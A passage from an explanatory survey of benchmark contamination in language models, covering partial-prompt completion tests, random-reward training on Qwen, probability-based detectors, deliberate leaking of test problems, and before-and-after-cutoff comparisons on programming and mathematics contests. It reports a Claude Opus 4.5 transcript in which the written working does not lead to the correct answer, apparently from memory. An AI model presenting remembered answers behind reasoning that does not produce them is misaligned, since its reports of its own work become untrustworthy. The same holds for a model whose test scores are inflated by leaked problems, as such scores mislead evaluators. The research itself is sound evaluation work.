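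Wu and colleagues also tested base and finished versions of models in the newer Qwen3 series. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the base version of Qwen3-14B reconstructed the rest for 43.6% of MATH-500 and a third of AIME 2024. The finished version did so for 7.4% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2024. The later training hid almost all the evidence that the model had been trained on the problems. Commercial developers usually offer only finished models, so an outsider who finds no completions has learned very little about whether the model saw the problems in training.

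The prompt's format also affects the result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, answered 53.6% correctly without Qwen's chat template, the standard text that marks the user's turn, and 20.2% with it.

### Random rewards and the arithmetic test

Contamination became part of a dispute about reinforcement learning in 2025. Shao and colleagues had reported that Qwen models improve on standard mathematics tests even when their attempts are rewarded at random. A real gain in mathematical ability would be very strange, because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

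Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH-500, giving each attempt a reward of 1 at random with probability one half. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved markedly, while Llama 3.1-8B gained little or got worse. Rewarding a popular wrong answer had a similar effect. Part of Qwen's gain came from formatting. Before this training, the model scored 50.6% with the chat template and 72.2% without it, and training with the template mostly raised the score to the level the model had already reached without the template.

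Two explanations remained for the difference between Qwen and Llama. Qwen might have memorized the test, or it might be stronger at mathematics, so that even training with random rewards brings out its ability. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if strength were the cause, random rewards should also help on problems Qwen could not have seen. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions by joining whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, with 1 to 20 random operations. They then trained the model on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others.

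Answers to such expressions are often long decimals, so a reward only for exact answers would almost never come. Wu and colleagues used a reward that falls gradually with the error:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the correct one. The formula above omits a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200 and the model answers 200.5, the first penalty is 0.25 and the second is about 0.001, so the reward is about 0.75.

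With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on expressions of 5 and 10 steps, and its average reward passed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on 5-step expressions faded on 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones quickly ruined the model. Llama never passed its own best of 16, even with correct rewards. Wu and colleagues accept that Qwen is the stronger model, but they conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500 rather than this strength.

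The experiment rules out the simplest version of the rival explanation, that a strong model improves on anything under random rewards. But newness isn't the only difference between the long calculations and MATH-500 problems. The calculations test accuracy over many steps and seldom require the model to find an approach, and the reward was also of a different kind. Applying random rewards to new contest problems stated in words would be a closer comparison, but Wu and colleagues report no such test.

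Their account of the mechanism is also compatible with the rival explanation. The training algorithm, GRPO, uses *clipping*, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, here to within 20% of its old value. Random rewards push probabilities up and down with no overall direction, and clipping pushes a probability back when it leaves the permitted range. For a token with probability 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and clipping pushes back at both ends. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so only the upward push at the lower end remains.

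Random rewards thus strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. Wu and colleagues believe that on MATH-500 this is memorized answers. But a model can also be confident because it knows how to solve the problem, and random rewards would then strengthen a skill. According to Wu and colleagues, Shao and colleagues favour an explanation of this sort, in which training brings out habits the model already had, such as solving problems by writing code. Wu and colleagues reply that random rewards changed Qwen's solutions much less on MATH-500 than on arithmetic (the ROUGE-L between old and new solutions was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on arithmetic), as one would expect if Qwen were reciting, though one would expect much the same if Qwen were confident because it knew how to solve the MATH-500 problems.

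Under either explanation, the rise in MATH-500 scores doesn't show that random rewards teach mathematics. To show that a training method improves mathematical ability, researchers need a test that the model hasn't seen, and preferably a second family of models, since many of the reported gains occurred only with Qwen.

### A right answer after wrong working

Sometimes a model's work on the full problem reveals that it remembers the problem. Anthropic published such a case for Claude Opus 4.5, on an AIME 2025 problem about the divisors of 2025. The task is to find the probability that a random subset of these divisors is nonempty and has 2025 as its least common multiple. The answer is *m* + *n*, where *m*/*n* is that probability in lowest terms.

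Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 5 × 3 = 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A subset has least common multiple 2025 if at least one member is divisible by 3⁴ and at least one by 5². Twelve divisors are not divisible by 3⁴, ten are not divisible by 5², and eight are divisible by neither. The number of suitable subsets is therefore

2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904

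The model reached this number too, though it swapped the labels of the two middle terms. It then wrongly subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the calculation had already removed because it contains no multiple of 3⁴. This gave 27,903/32,768, which the model correctly found to be in lowest terms. The numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, which is too large for an AIME answer, but the model wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 equals 237.

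The answer, 237, is correct. The right fraction is 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237. But the model's written work doesn't contain 109 or 128, or any step that leads to them.

Memory is the most likely source of the answer, since staff at Anthropic found AIME solutions still in the training data after filtering. A lucky guess is very unlikely. The model might instead have corrected the count and reduced the fraction internally without writing out those steps, because a model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of how it reaches an answer.

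Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.8% on AIME 2025 without tools, averaged over five runs, and Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated this. Remembering one problem could add at most 3.3 percentage points. Anthropic says the same thing happened on some other AIME questions but doesn't say how many, so we can't tell from the transcript how far to discount the score. Checking working against answers also reveals memorization only when the working is flawed, because a model that remembers the official solution can write out flawless working.

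### How likely the model finds the text

Other detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. Training raises the probability of the texts in the training data, so a model should assign a higher probability to a text it has seen than to a similar new one. Detectors usually use the *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability, which is 0 for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less likely tokens.

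Most tokens are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on the text. For example, almost any model gives "of" a high probability after "multiples". The detector *Min-K%* therefore averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, usually the lowest 20%. The question about multiples of 7 but not of 5 has 14 tokens, so Min-K% would average about three of them, probably the numbers 1000, 7 and 5. Suppose that a model that wasn't trained on the question gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, for an average log-probability of −2.5. A model trained on many copies of the question might give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, for an average of −0.5.

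A score of −0.5 doesn't by itself prove that the model remembers a problem, because a new problem with round numbers and familiar phrases might score as high. For comparison, the tester needs similar problems that the model certainly hasn't seen, or a second model to show how predictable the text is anyway. A detector called *LiRA* uses a second model, dividing the tested model's average log-probability by that of a reference model trained on similar data. All these methods need the model's probabilities, so they can't be used with a service that returns only text.

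### Contaminating models on purpose

Testing how well such detectors work on models that reason at length requires knowing what the models were trained on. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore added test problems to the training data themselves. They used six tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench, and two sets of science and quantitative questions, GPQA Diamond and Minerva Math.

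In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues leaked a random half of each test and kept the other half for comparison. The model QwQ-32B made up to 64 attempts at each leaked problem. They added one correct solution to the fine-tuning data, or an incorrect one if all attempts failed. Each leaked problem and its solution appeared three times, making up 1,866 of the 11,866 training examples. The other 10,000 came from a public collection, from which they had removed anything that shared 13 consecutive tokens with the tests.

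#### How much the scores rose

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.2% over the six full tests after fine-tuning on this mixture, and 38.4% after fine-tuning on only the clean examples, so leaking half the problems added 8.8 points.

The training data for a separate run included all of the problems, again in three copies alongside 10,000 clean examples. The table compares this run with two clean runs of different sizes. It shows percentage scores on the five mathematics and quantitative tests, but the average in the last row also includes GPQA Diamond.

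| Test | 15,000 clean examples | 10,000 clean examples plus the tests | 1.2 million clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.8 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| Minerva Math | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| Average of six tests | 42.5 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

The leak raised the average score by 10.8 points. It raised the AIME 2025 score by 18.3 points, or between five and six of the 30 problems, but did not raise the AMC 2023 score. The model's training data contained three copies of a solution to each AIME problem, and the study's usual recipe makes five passes over the data, yet the model failed 60% of these problems. By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues saw near-perfect recitation after about 100 copies in pretraining.

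The model trained on 1.2 million clean examples beat the contaminated one by 20 points on AIME 2025 and by 7.9 points on average, though the contaminated model scored higher on Minerva Math and GPQA Diamond. A leak of this size can make a weak model look mediocre, but here it didn't make one score as well overall as a much better-trained model.

#### Detection after more training

Wang and colleagues then tried ten detectors on the models that had seen half of each test. They measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen leaked problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unleaked one. A perfect detector would reach 100%, and guessing would reach 50%. They mostly ran the detectors on solutions the model itself had written, eight per problem, because outsiders don't have the solutions used in training. Plain average log-probability had a success rate of 75% on solutions, but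 only 52% on the wording of the questions. This gap makes sense because fine-tuning had trained the model to write solutions rather than repeat questions.

The table shows four of the ten, averaged across the six tests. The first three columns of figures are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, right after the leak and then after reinforcement learning on other problems. The last column gives the range across four models that already reasoned well before the leak.

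| Detector | After the leak | After 64 more steps | After 156 more steps | Leak as the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89 | 80 | 72 | 52–66 |
| Average log-probability | 75 | 61 | 51 | 55–63 |
| Min-K% | 75 | 61 | 51 | 55–62 |
| Partial-prompt completion | 53 | 52 | 53 | 50–57 |

Right after the leak, several detectors could often identify the leaked problems. After 156 steps of reinforcement learning, a short run by current standards, Min-K% was no better than chance. On Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Min-K% fell from 85% to 59% and LiRA from 87% to 55%. Detection also weakened on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, where LiRA fell from 80% to 71% after a short run.

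The older tests complicate the comparison because Qwen2.5 had probably seen some of their "unleaked" problems in pretraining. AIME 2025 came out after the model, and LiRA still fell from 100% to 54% on it, so pretraining exposure doesn't explain the loss of evidence. Any single AIME figure is imprecise, though, because with 15 leaked and 15 unleaked problems, the score of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 11 points.

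The partial-prompt test failed from the start. Wang and colleagues had to show the models the first 80% of each problem, because with shorter fragments the models began solving the problem instead of continuing the text. More importantly, the test detects memory of a question's wording, but the models had learned solutions from this leak. A model fine-tuned on solved contest problems may therefore pass a test that would expose a leak in pretraining.

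#### Why the evidence fades

The effect of contamination persisted after further training on clean problems. After 64 steps of reinforcement learning on such problems, the contaminated Qwen model averaged 45.6%. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare this model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. A clean model with the same further training scored 40.5%, which makes the inflation 5.0 points. Further fine-tuning on clean examples also left both the score and the evidence of contamination in place.

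Wang and colleagues trace the fading to clipping, a rule also involved in the dispute over random rewards. When they trained the model on its own correct solutions without clipping, the average log-probability still identified leaked problems 78% of the time. With a variant that used clipping, the figure fell to 58%. When they removed only the clipping from that variant, it was 74%.

Their explanation is that clipping closes a gap that detectors depend on, in which a model assigns higher probability to its correct solutions to leaked problems than to its correct solutions to unleaked ones. Correct solutions to unleaked problems vary more, and clipping weakens the influence of the most unusual ones. The probability of correct solutions then rises faster on unleaked problems, and the gap closes. Their proof assumes that reinforcement learning uses the test problems themselves, but the gap also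 closed in runs that used other problems, so the runs with and without clipping are stronger evidence than the proof.

Wang and colleagues also put test problems into the reinforcement learning data, which none of the studies of repeated copies had done. Compared with clean reinforcement learning, this lowered Qwen's average score by 0.8 points and raised Llama's by 2.2. The runs were short, and developers train for far longer at this stage, so test problems leaked there could still affect scores.

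#### Leaks in the last stage

In the final experiment, Wang and colleagues trained four finished reasoning models for seven passes on only leaked problems with worked solutions. The leaked problems again made up half of each test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, and its AIME 2025 score rose from 33.3% to 51.7%. The other three models' average scores rose by between 2.7 and 9.4 points. The detectors could hardly separate leaked from unleaked problems in any of the four models.

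These models had become more confident on both halves of the tests, by similar amounts. This resembles the gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found on the unseen half after training on near-copies. If a leak improves a model on the whole test, a detector that compares the two halves finds no difference, even though the overall score has risen.

"Near random" is slightly too strong for large tests. On OlympiadBench, with 337 problems in each half, average log-probability picked out leaked problems 58% of the time for the DeepSeek model based on Llama. The standard error is about 2 points, so this result is unlikely to be chance. But such a small edge is useless for judging a single problem, and on a contest of 30 problems it would be hard to distinguish from chance. Outsiders also rarely have unleaked problems to compare with, because a contest's problems are usually all posted online together.

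These detectors can therefore find nothing even when contamination has inflated a model's score by more than 10 points. A clean result is stronger evidence for a base model, where partial prompts have exposed leaks, than for a finished model after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues ask developers to release versions of a model from several stages of training, so that outsiders can look for leaks before later stages hide them.

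## Comparing programming scores before and after the training cutoff

Anyone who can send problems to a finished model can test it for contamination by comparing its scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. This may reveal leaks that a search for traces of memorization misses. Programming contests suit the comparison because they run all year, and the contest date shows which side of the cutoff each problem falls on. The drop in score from the older problems to the newer ones estimates how much contamination inflated the older score.

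The comparison works only if the older and newer problems are equally hard. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones from before its cutoff, and 70% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones from after it. If three quarters of the older problems but only half of the newer ones are easy, its overall score falls from 65% to 45%. With the older mix, the newer results would give 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 20 = 57.5%, so the change in mix accounts for 12.5 points of the 20-point fall, and at most 7.5 points are inflation.

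Even with perfect matching, the comparison only detects the effect of having seen the contest. A new problem can still have semantic duplicates in the training data, such as an older problem that the same algorithm solves. These duplicates help the model with problems from both before and after the cutoff, so the comparison largely misses their effect.

### GPT-4 and the copies on GitHub

In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, Horace He reported on Twitter that it had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison on a larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They tested GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a stated training cutoff of September 2021, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. Each model wrote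 one program per problem, and its score on the problem was the share of test cases the program passed.

Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They then fitted a regression of this form:

log-odds of passing a test case = *c* + *d* × difficulty + *g* × log(GitHub count)

The three coefficients could differ before and after the cutoff. The table shows the odds ratio for GitHub presence, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. This ratio is the factor that multiplies the odds of passing when the logarithm of the count rises by one, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

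| Model | Before September 2021 | After September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.025 (1.019–1.031) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |

Among problems published before its September 2021 training cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those with more copies on GitHub. This link disappeared for problems published after the cutoff. That is better evidence of contamination than a fall in scores alone, which could mean only that the newer problems were harder. The link is measured among problems from the same period. If widely copied problems were easier for some other reason, such as clearer wording or more familiar techniques, GPT-4 should have kept doing better on them after the cutoff. It didn't, as we would expect if copies helped only through training. GPT-4 still passed enough tests on the newer problems for difficulty to predict its results, so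 the link didn't disappear just because the model failed everything.

The effect is small. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with a hundred times as many GitHub mentions as another has about 1.22 times the odds of being solved, which would raise a 50% chance to 55%. But a model could also have seen every old problem on Codeforces itself, and comparing widely copied problems with rarely copied ones wouldn't measure how much that inflated its scores.

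The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is much less clear, since its two intervals overlap and the effect may not have changed. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this model may have seen more problems from after its cutoff. All the intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats each test case as an independent trial. In practice, a program tends to pass or fail many of a problem's tests together, and some problems have more than 500 tests. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could have influenced both a problem's exposure and the models' success on it.

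They ran the same analysis on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. The answer is usually a single number, and the models had to give it directly. Before the cutoff, GitHub presence had a larger effect here, with an odds ratio of 1.478 for GPT-4. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 newer puzzles, so the regression can't estimate a GitHub effect for the later period, and its odds ratio of 1.000 is meaningless. The drop to zero is more informative than the regression. A model that can't run code has few ways to find a number that takes a long computation, so memory is a likely source of its earlier correct answers.

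### LiveCodeBench and its built-in controls

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison by date part of a standard test. The first paper used 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 (267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces). Each problem carries the date of its contest, so a tester can score a model on problems from any chosen period. If a developer doesn't publish a training cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and its score is the average share that passed every test.

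A 33-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had the largest drop. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September, the month of its release. Its chat version also fell sharply after August. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches the cutoff Jain and colleagues give for it.

Two further comparisons suggest that contamination is the likely cause. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable over the same months, so the models weren't worse at recent problems in general. Other models also showed no drastic change on the LeetCode problems. One of them, GPT-4-Turbo, had a cutoff of April 2023, before the first problem in the set. If LeetCode's problems had become harder in September, GPT-4-Turbo's score should have dropped too.

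Chance can't explain the DeepSeek result either. LeetCode supplied about 18 problems a month, so a score of 60% for one month has a standard error of about 12 points, far smaller than the fall to zero. The evidence against Codestral, a model from the French company Mistral, is weaker. It scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. Even if these figures cover all three sites, the later period includes only about 150 problems, and the 8.2-point difference has a standard error of about 4.4 points.

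A programming language can serve as a control in the same way. *Perish or Flourish* (2026), a study of how well models write code in different languages, sorted its tasks by release date. In Java, GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, its scores were low before the cutoff and stayed stable after it. This pattern is consistent with Java and Scala solutions having leaked into the training data, but low scores also have less room to fall.

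At least one check found no such cliff in more recent models. *InteractBench* (2026), a set of contest problems that withhold part of the information a program needs, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and three open models. For each year, it averaged each model's score over all problems from that year or later. The averages changed only gradually for all six models.

This method could hide a sudden drop in scores, because its averages combine several years. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from each year between 2019 and 2024 but only 40% of those from 2025, with the same number of problems each year. Its average is 57% for problems from 2019 on, 55% from 2022 on, 50% from 2024 on, and 40% for 2025 alone. The sudden 20-point drop then looks like a gradual decline that gets steeper. Comparing each model's scores before and after its own training cutoff would be a more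 sensitive test.

### The falling ratings on LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, from problems in Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students. They left out LeetCode because they considered it too easy and too prone to contamination. They collected 584 problems up to April 2025, capturing each during its contest, before any solutions were online.

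Their main measure is a rating on the Codeforces scale, which works like the Elo ratings of chess players. Each problem has a rating *d*, set after the contest from the results of human contestants. A contestant or model with rating *r* solves it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400))

A model's rating is the *r* that best fits its pattern of solved and failed problems, with some pull towards a preset average.

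Ratings dropped sharply on the most recent contests. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points within a few rounds, ending at around 1400. OpenAI's o3-mini also fell sharply. A drop from 2300 to 1900 lowers a model's chance of solving a problem rated 2300 from 50% to about 9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chance of solving a problem rated 2000 would have fallen from about 50% to 3%.

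#### Reasons for the fall other than contamination

Leaked problems don't explain this drop well, because the models have different training cutoffs. Zheng and colleagues list cutoffs of September 2023 for o3-mini, May 2024 for o4-mini-high and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If leaked problems had raised the earlier ratings, each model should have dropped after its own cutoff, and o3-mini more than a year before Gemini. Instead, all three did badly on the latest contests, which suggests that the contests had changed.

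Zheng and colleagues don't blame contamination either. They suggest that setters now choose problems that current models are bad at, to stop contestants from cheating with AI, and that the style of contests may also have changed. Either change would lower a model's rating without making the contest harder for people. Problem ratings come from human results, so a problem that is easy for people but hard for models gets a low rating, and a model that fails it loses a lot of rating points. Cheating could have a similar effect, because if many contestants solve a problem with a model's help, the problem's rating drops and a model gains less by solving it.

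Ratings also depend heavily on the kind of contest. Codeforces holds separate rounds for beginners, for strong contestants and for everyone, as well as educational rounds that teach standard techniques. In the results of Zheng and colleagues, o4-mini-high had a rating of 2235 on educational rounds and 1840 on rounds open to everyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rating of 1838 on educational rounds and 1402 on the hardest division. A run of educational rounds followed by open ones would therefore lower o4-mini-high's rating by about 400 points, as much as the entire reported decline.

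Ratings from a few contests are also very imprecise. In a round with six problems rated 800, 1200, 1600, 2000, 2400 and 2800, the formula gives an average of 4.2 problems solved for a model rated 2300 and 3.2 for a model rated 1900, so a difference of 400 rating points amounts to one problem. The number solved also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 problems, or about 270 rating points. If the ratings at the start and end of the slide each came from one such round, a fall of 400 points would be barely larger than its standard error. Pure luck is less likely because three models fell together, but they all faced the same problems, so an unusual round would have affected all of them.

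It's hard to collect enough rounds to reduce this noise. *When Elo Lies* (2026), a study of biases in Codeforces ratings for models, began with 79 contests from February to September 2025. Some problems accept several correct answers and need a special checking program. After dropping the problems that lacked a reliable checker, the study had 37 complete contests left. Only three contests in the final set were from the hardest division.

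Wrong cutoff dates usually make inflation look smaller than it is. If training data runs past the stated cutoff, some leaked problems end up in the "new" group and raise its score. If the data effectively ends earlier, some unseen problems end up in the "old" group and lower its score. Both errors shrink the gap between the two scores. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI has said GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Published cutoff dates also sometimes differ. Jain and colleagues put GPT-4o's cutoff in November 2023, whereas Zheng and colleagues list 30 September 2023 for a later version of the same model. A month or two makes little difference over ten years of problems, but it matters when only a few months of new problems exist.

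### OpenAI's own Codeforces ratings

Unlike outsiders, a developer knows its model's real training cutoff and can search the training data. OpenAI used both advantages in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which reports a Codeforces rating of 2724 for an early version of o3. That would place it among the top 200 active contestants. The older reasoning model o1 reached 1673, and GPT-4o reached 808.

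OpenAI simulated 12 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, all open to the strongest contestants and all after the cutoff for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also used embeddings to search for the test problems and reports that the model hadn't seen them in training. It doesn't describe how it searched or how close a match had to be to count, so outsiders can't verify the result. The contest dates are stronger evidence against contamination, and they all fall after the September 2023 cutoff that Zheng and colleagues list for the related o3-mini.

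OpenAI gives no rating for o3 on contests from before the cutoff. Its report therefore supports treating the 2724 rating as uncontaminated, but doesn't show how much contamination would have inflated a rating on older contests.

The rating also depends on a generous procedure. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, a learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI submitted up to ten. On one problem rated 2100, only 25 of the programs were correct, but the third submission was one of them, so the problem counted as solved. The effects of different procedures can easily be mistaken for contamination. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, while Zheng and colleagues measured 2116 for its high-effort version with a single attempt and no tools. When they gave the medium-effort version ten attempts instead of one, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They attribute most of the remaining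 gap to OpenAI's use of tools, such as running code before submitting it.

The per-problem results also show that human difficulty ratings can be poor predictors of which problems a model will solve. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2724 should solve a problem rated 2000 about 98% of the time and a problem rated 3300 about 4% of the time. In one contest, o3 failed a problem rated 2000, and only 1 of the 1,162 programs it wrote for that problem was correct. In another, it solved a problem rated 3300, with 138 correct programs. Matching old and new problems by human rating therefore removes only part of the difference in difficulty, and a comparison needs many problems for such exceptions to average out.

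### Live contests and the latest scores

The safest date-based test is to run the model during the contest, before the problems are public, so that its training data can't contain them, whatever its stated cutoff. OpenAI did this at the 2024 IOI with a version of o1 that it had trained further for programming. The system had ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem, the same limits as the contestants. It scored 213 out of 600 points, about the middle of the field.

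At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems during the contest. The lowest-ranked human team to win gold placed fourth and solved nine. Google DeepMind also reported a gold-medal result.

In 2026, a system at the chip maker NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600 at the IOI, above the best human contestant's 498.27 and the gold threshold of 361.12. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, ran it live under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the run was unofficial and the IOI didn't supervise it. The system used up to 760 high-end graphics processors at once and wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem, from which it chose its 50 submissions. The score therefore reflects the whole system, and a single attempt by the model would score far lower.

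The model had trained on solutions to many other contest problems of the same kind, drawn from a collection of 22,000 that goes back two decades. Its training may well have included semantic duplicates of problems in the 2026 paper, but it can't have memorized the answers to that paper.

Ficek and colleagues also tested Ultra-CC, a general version of the model, on contests from 2025. They had removed those problems from their own fine-tuning data, but the model they started from dates from 2026, and its earlier training could have included them. The table separates such results from the live ones.

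| Contest | System | Result | Did the model predate the contest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI's o1 version for the IOI | 213 of 600 | Yes, live run |
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 395.6 of 600 | Yes by its stated cutoff, but OpenAI tested it afterwards |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI's system | 12 of 12 problems | Yes, live run |
| ICPC 2025 | Ultra-CC | 9.6 of 12 on average | No |
| IOI 2025 | Ultra-CC | 502.0 of 600 on average | No |
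| IOI 2026 | Competition version of Ultra-CC | 535.4 of 600 | Yes, live run |

The last two rows allow a rough before-and-after comparison. For a closer match, Ficek and colleagues repeated the 2026 contest five times with the same general procedure as for 2025. The average was 521.7 points, about 20 more than in 2025. The gold threshold, which depends on contestants' ranks, fell from 438.3 to 361.12, so people found the 2026 problems harder. If remembered solutions had contributed much to the 2025 score, the 2026 score should have been lower.

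But the comparison isn't quite fair. By the time of the 2026 runs, Ficek and colleagues had trained a better version of the model on solutions from a different teacher model, and the runs may have used it. They had also chosen their methods by how well they did on IOI 2025, which Balunovic and colleagues would count as a form of contamination. This choice should have favoured the 2025 score, which makes the lack of a drop more convincing.

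Current scores on the standing tests are much harder to interpret. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, with 90.52%. Vals AI has archived the test because scores are close to the maximum. Claude Fable 5.1 is more than two years newer than the last problems in the original LiveCodeBench. It could have trained on all of them, so the test can no longer show whether its score is accurate.

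LiveCodeBench Pro leaves more room for scores to improve. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that collects published scores, gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a rating of 2887 and Gemini 3 Pro 2439. A rating of 2887 implies a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, compared with less than 1% for o4-mini-high's 2116. In Ficek and colleagues' own tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 83.8% and 78.2% of the selected LiveCodeBench Pro problems in single attempts. The two Gemini models and the two open models came out well after the first 584 problems, so they could have trained on them even though Zheng and colleagues collected the problems as the contests took place. It is therefore worth checking the contest dates behind such a score before treating it as uncontaminated.

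## Testing on newly held mathematics contests

Mathematics contests allow the same before-and-after comparison as programming contests, but with much less data. Codeforces holds rounds all year, while the AIME adds only 30 problems a year. A tester usually compares a model's score on one year's problems with its score on the next year's, then has to work out whether a drop occurred because the earlier problems had leaked into the training data, because the later ones were harder, or by chance.

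### How MathArena tests a new contest

The MathArena team (Balunovic and colleagues) tests models within hours of a contest, or a few days at most. For AIME 2026, it took the problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, whose forums also supply training data. The team uses each developer's recommended settings without tuning them, because picking the best of several setups would itself inflate the score. Each model answers every problem four times, and its score is the average of all its answers.

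The leaderboard flags models that came out after a contest, but a company could in theory update an older closed model in the days before the test. Balunovic and colleagues consider this risk minimal because training a model on new data takes much longer.

Marking needs care because there are so few problems. If the marking program misreads a model's correct answer to one AIME problem all four times, the model loses 3.3 points. For HMMT, the program also has to treat √8 and 2√2 as equal. A language model checks each answer separately, and people review the cases where it disagrees with the program. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the team's second paper, the two disagree on fewer than 1% of answers.

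### Correcting for a harder or easier year

A model may do worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 because the 2025 contest was harder. Balunovic and colleagues use human results to correct for this. They assume that a model should score at the same percentile of human contestants in both years.

Suppose a model scores 80% on AIME 2024 and 60% on AIME 2025, while the contestant at the 95th percentile scored 67% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. The easier 2024 exam then accounts for 7 of the 20 points between the model's scores, and the other 13 are the estimated inflation in its 2024 score.

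This correction assumes that contestants were about equally strong in both years and that the change in difficulty was the same for models as for people. The second assumption is less certain. Across the 2025 answer contests, models averaged 68.6% on number theory but only 48.8% on combinatorics. If one year's AIME had three more combinatorics problems than the other's and three fewer number theory problems, a typical model's score would differ by about 2 points (3/30 × 19.8), whether or not people found that exam harder. That is too little to explain a gap of 10 or 20 points, but exams can also differ within a topic. Balunovic and colleagues found that models solve many geometry problems by brute-force calculation with coordinates, so a geometry problem that is hard to solve this way may be much harder for a model than for a student.

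### The gaps on AIME and HMMT

After this correction, many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than expected from their AIME 2025 results, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, had the largest gap, at about 40 points. The gaps between 2024 and 2025 were much smaller on HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues attribute this to HMMT being less well known, which makes its problems less likely to be in training data.

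The QwQ result fits the partial-prompt tests by Wu and colleagues, in which another Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed AIME 2024 problems from fragments but had little success with AIME 2025. The two methods test for different signs of contamination, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

Some of the AIME gap may come from developers using AIME 2024 scores to choose between versions of a model, rather than from memorized answers. Either way, the older score overstates how well the model would do on a new contest, and any time horizon calculated from it would be too long.

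Models with inflated scores on the old exam were not necessarily weak. The table shows 2025 scores, in percent, for models released before the February 2025 contests.

| Model or group | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 81.7 | 48.3 |
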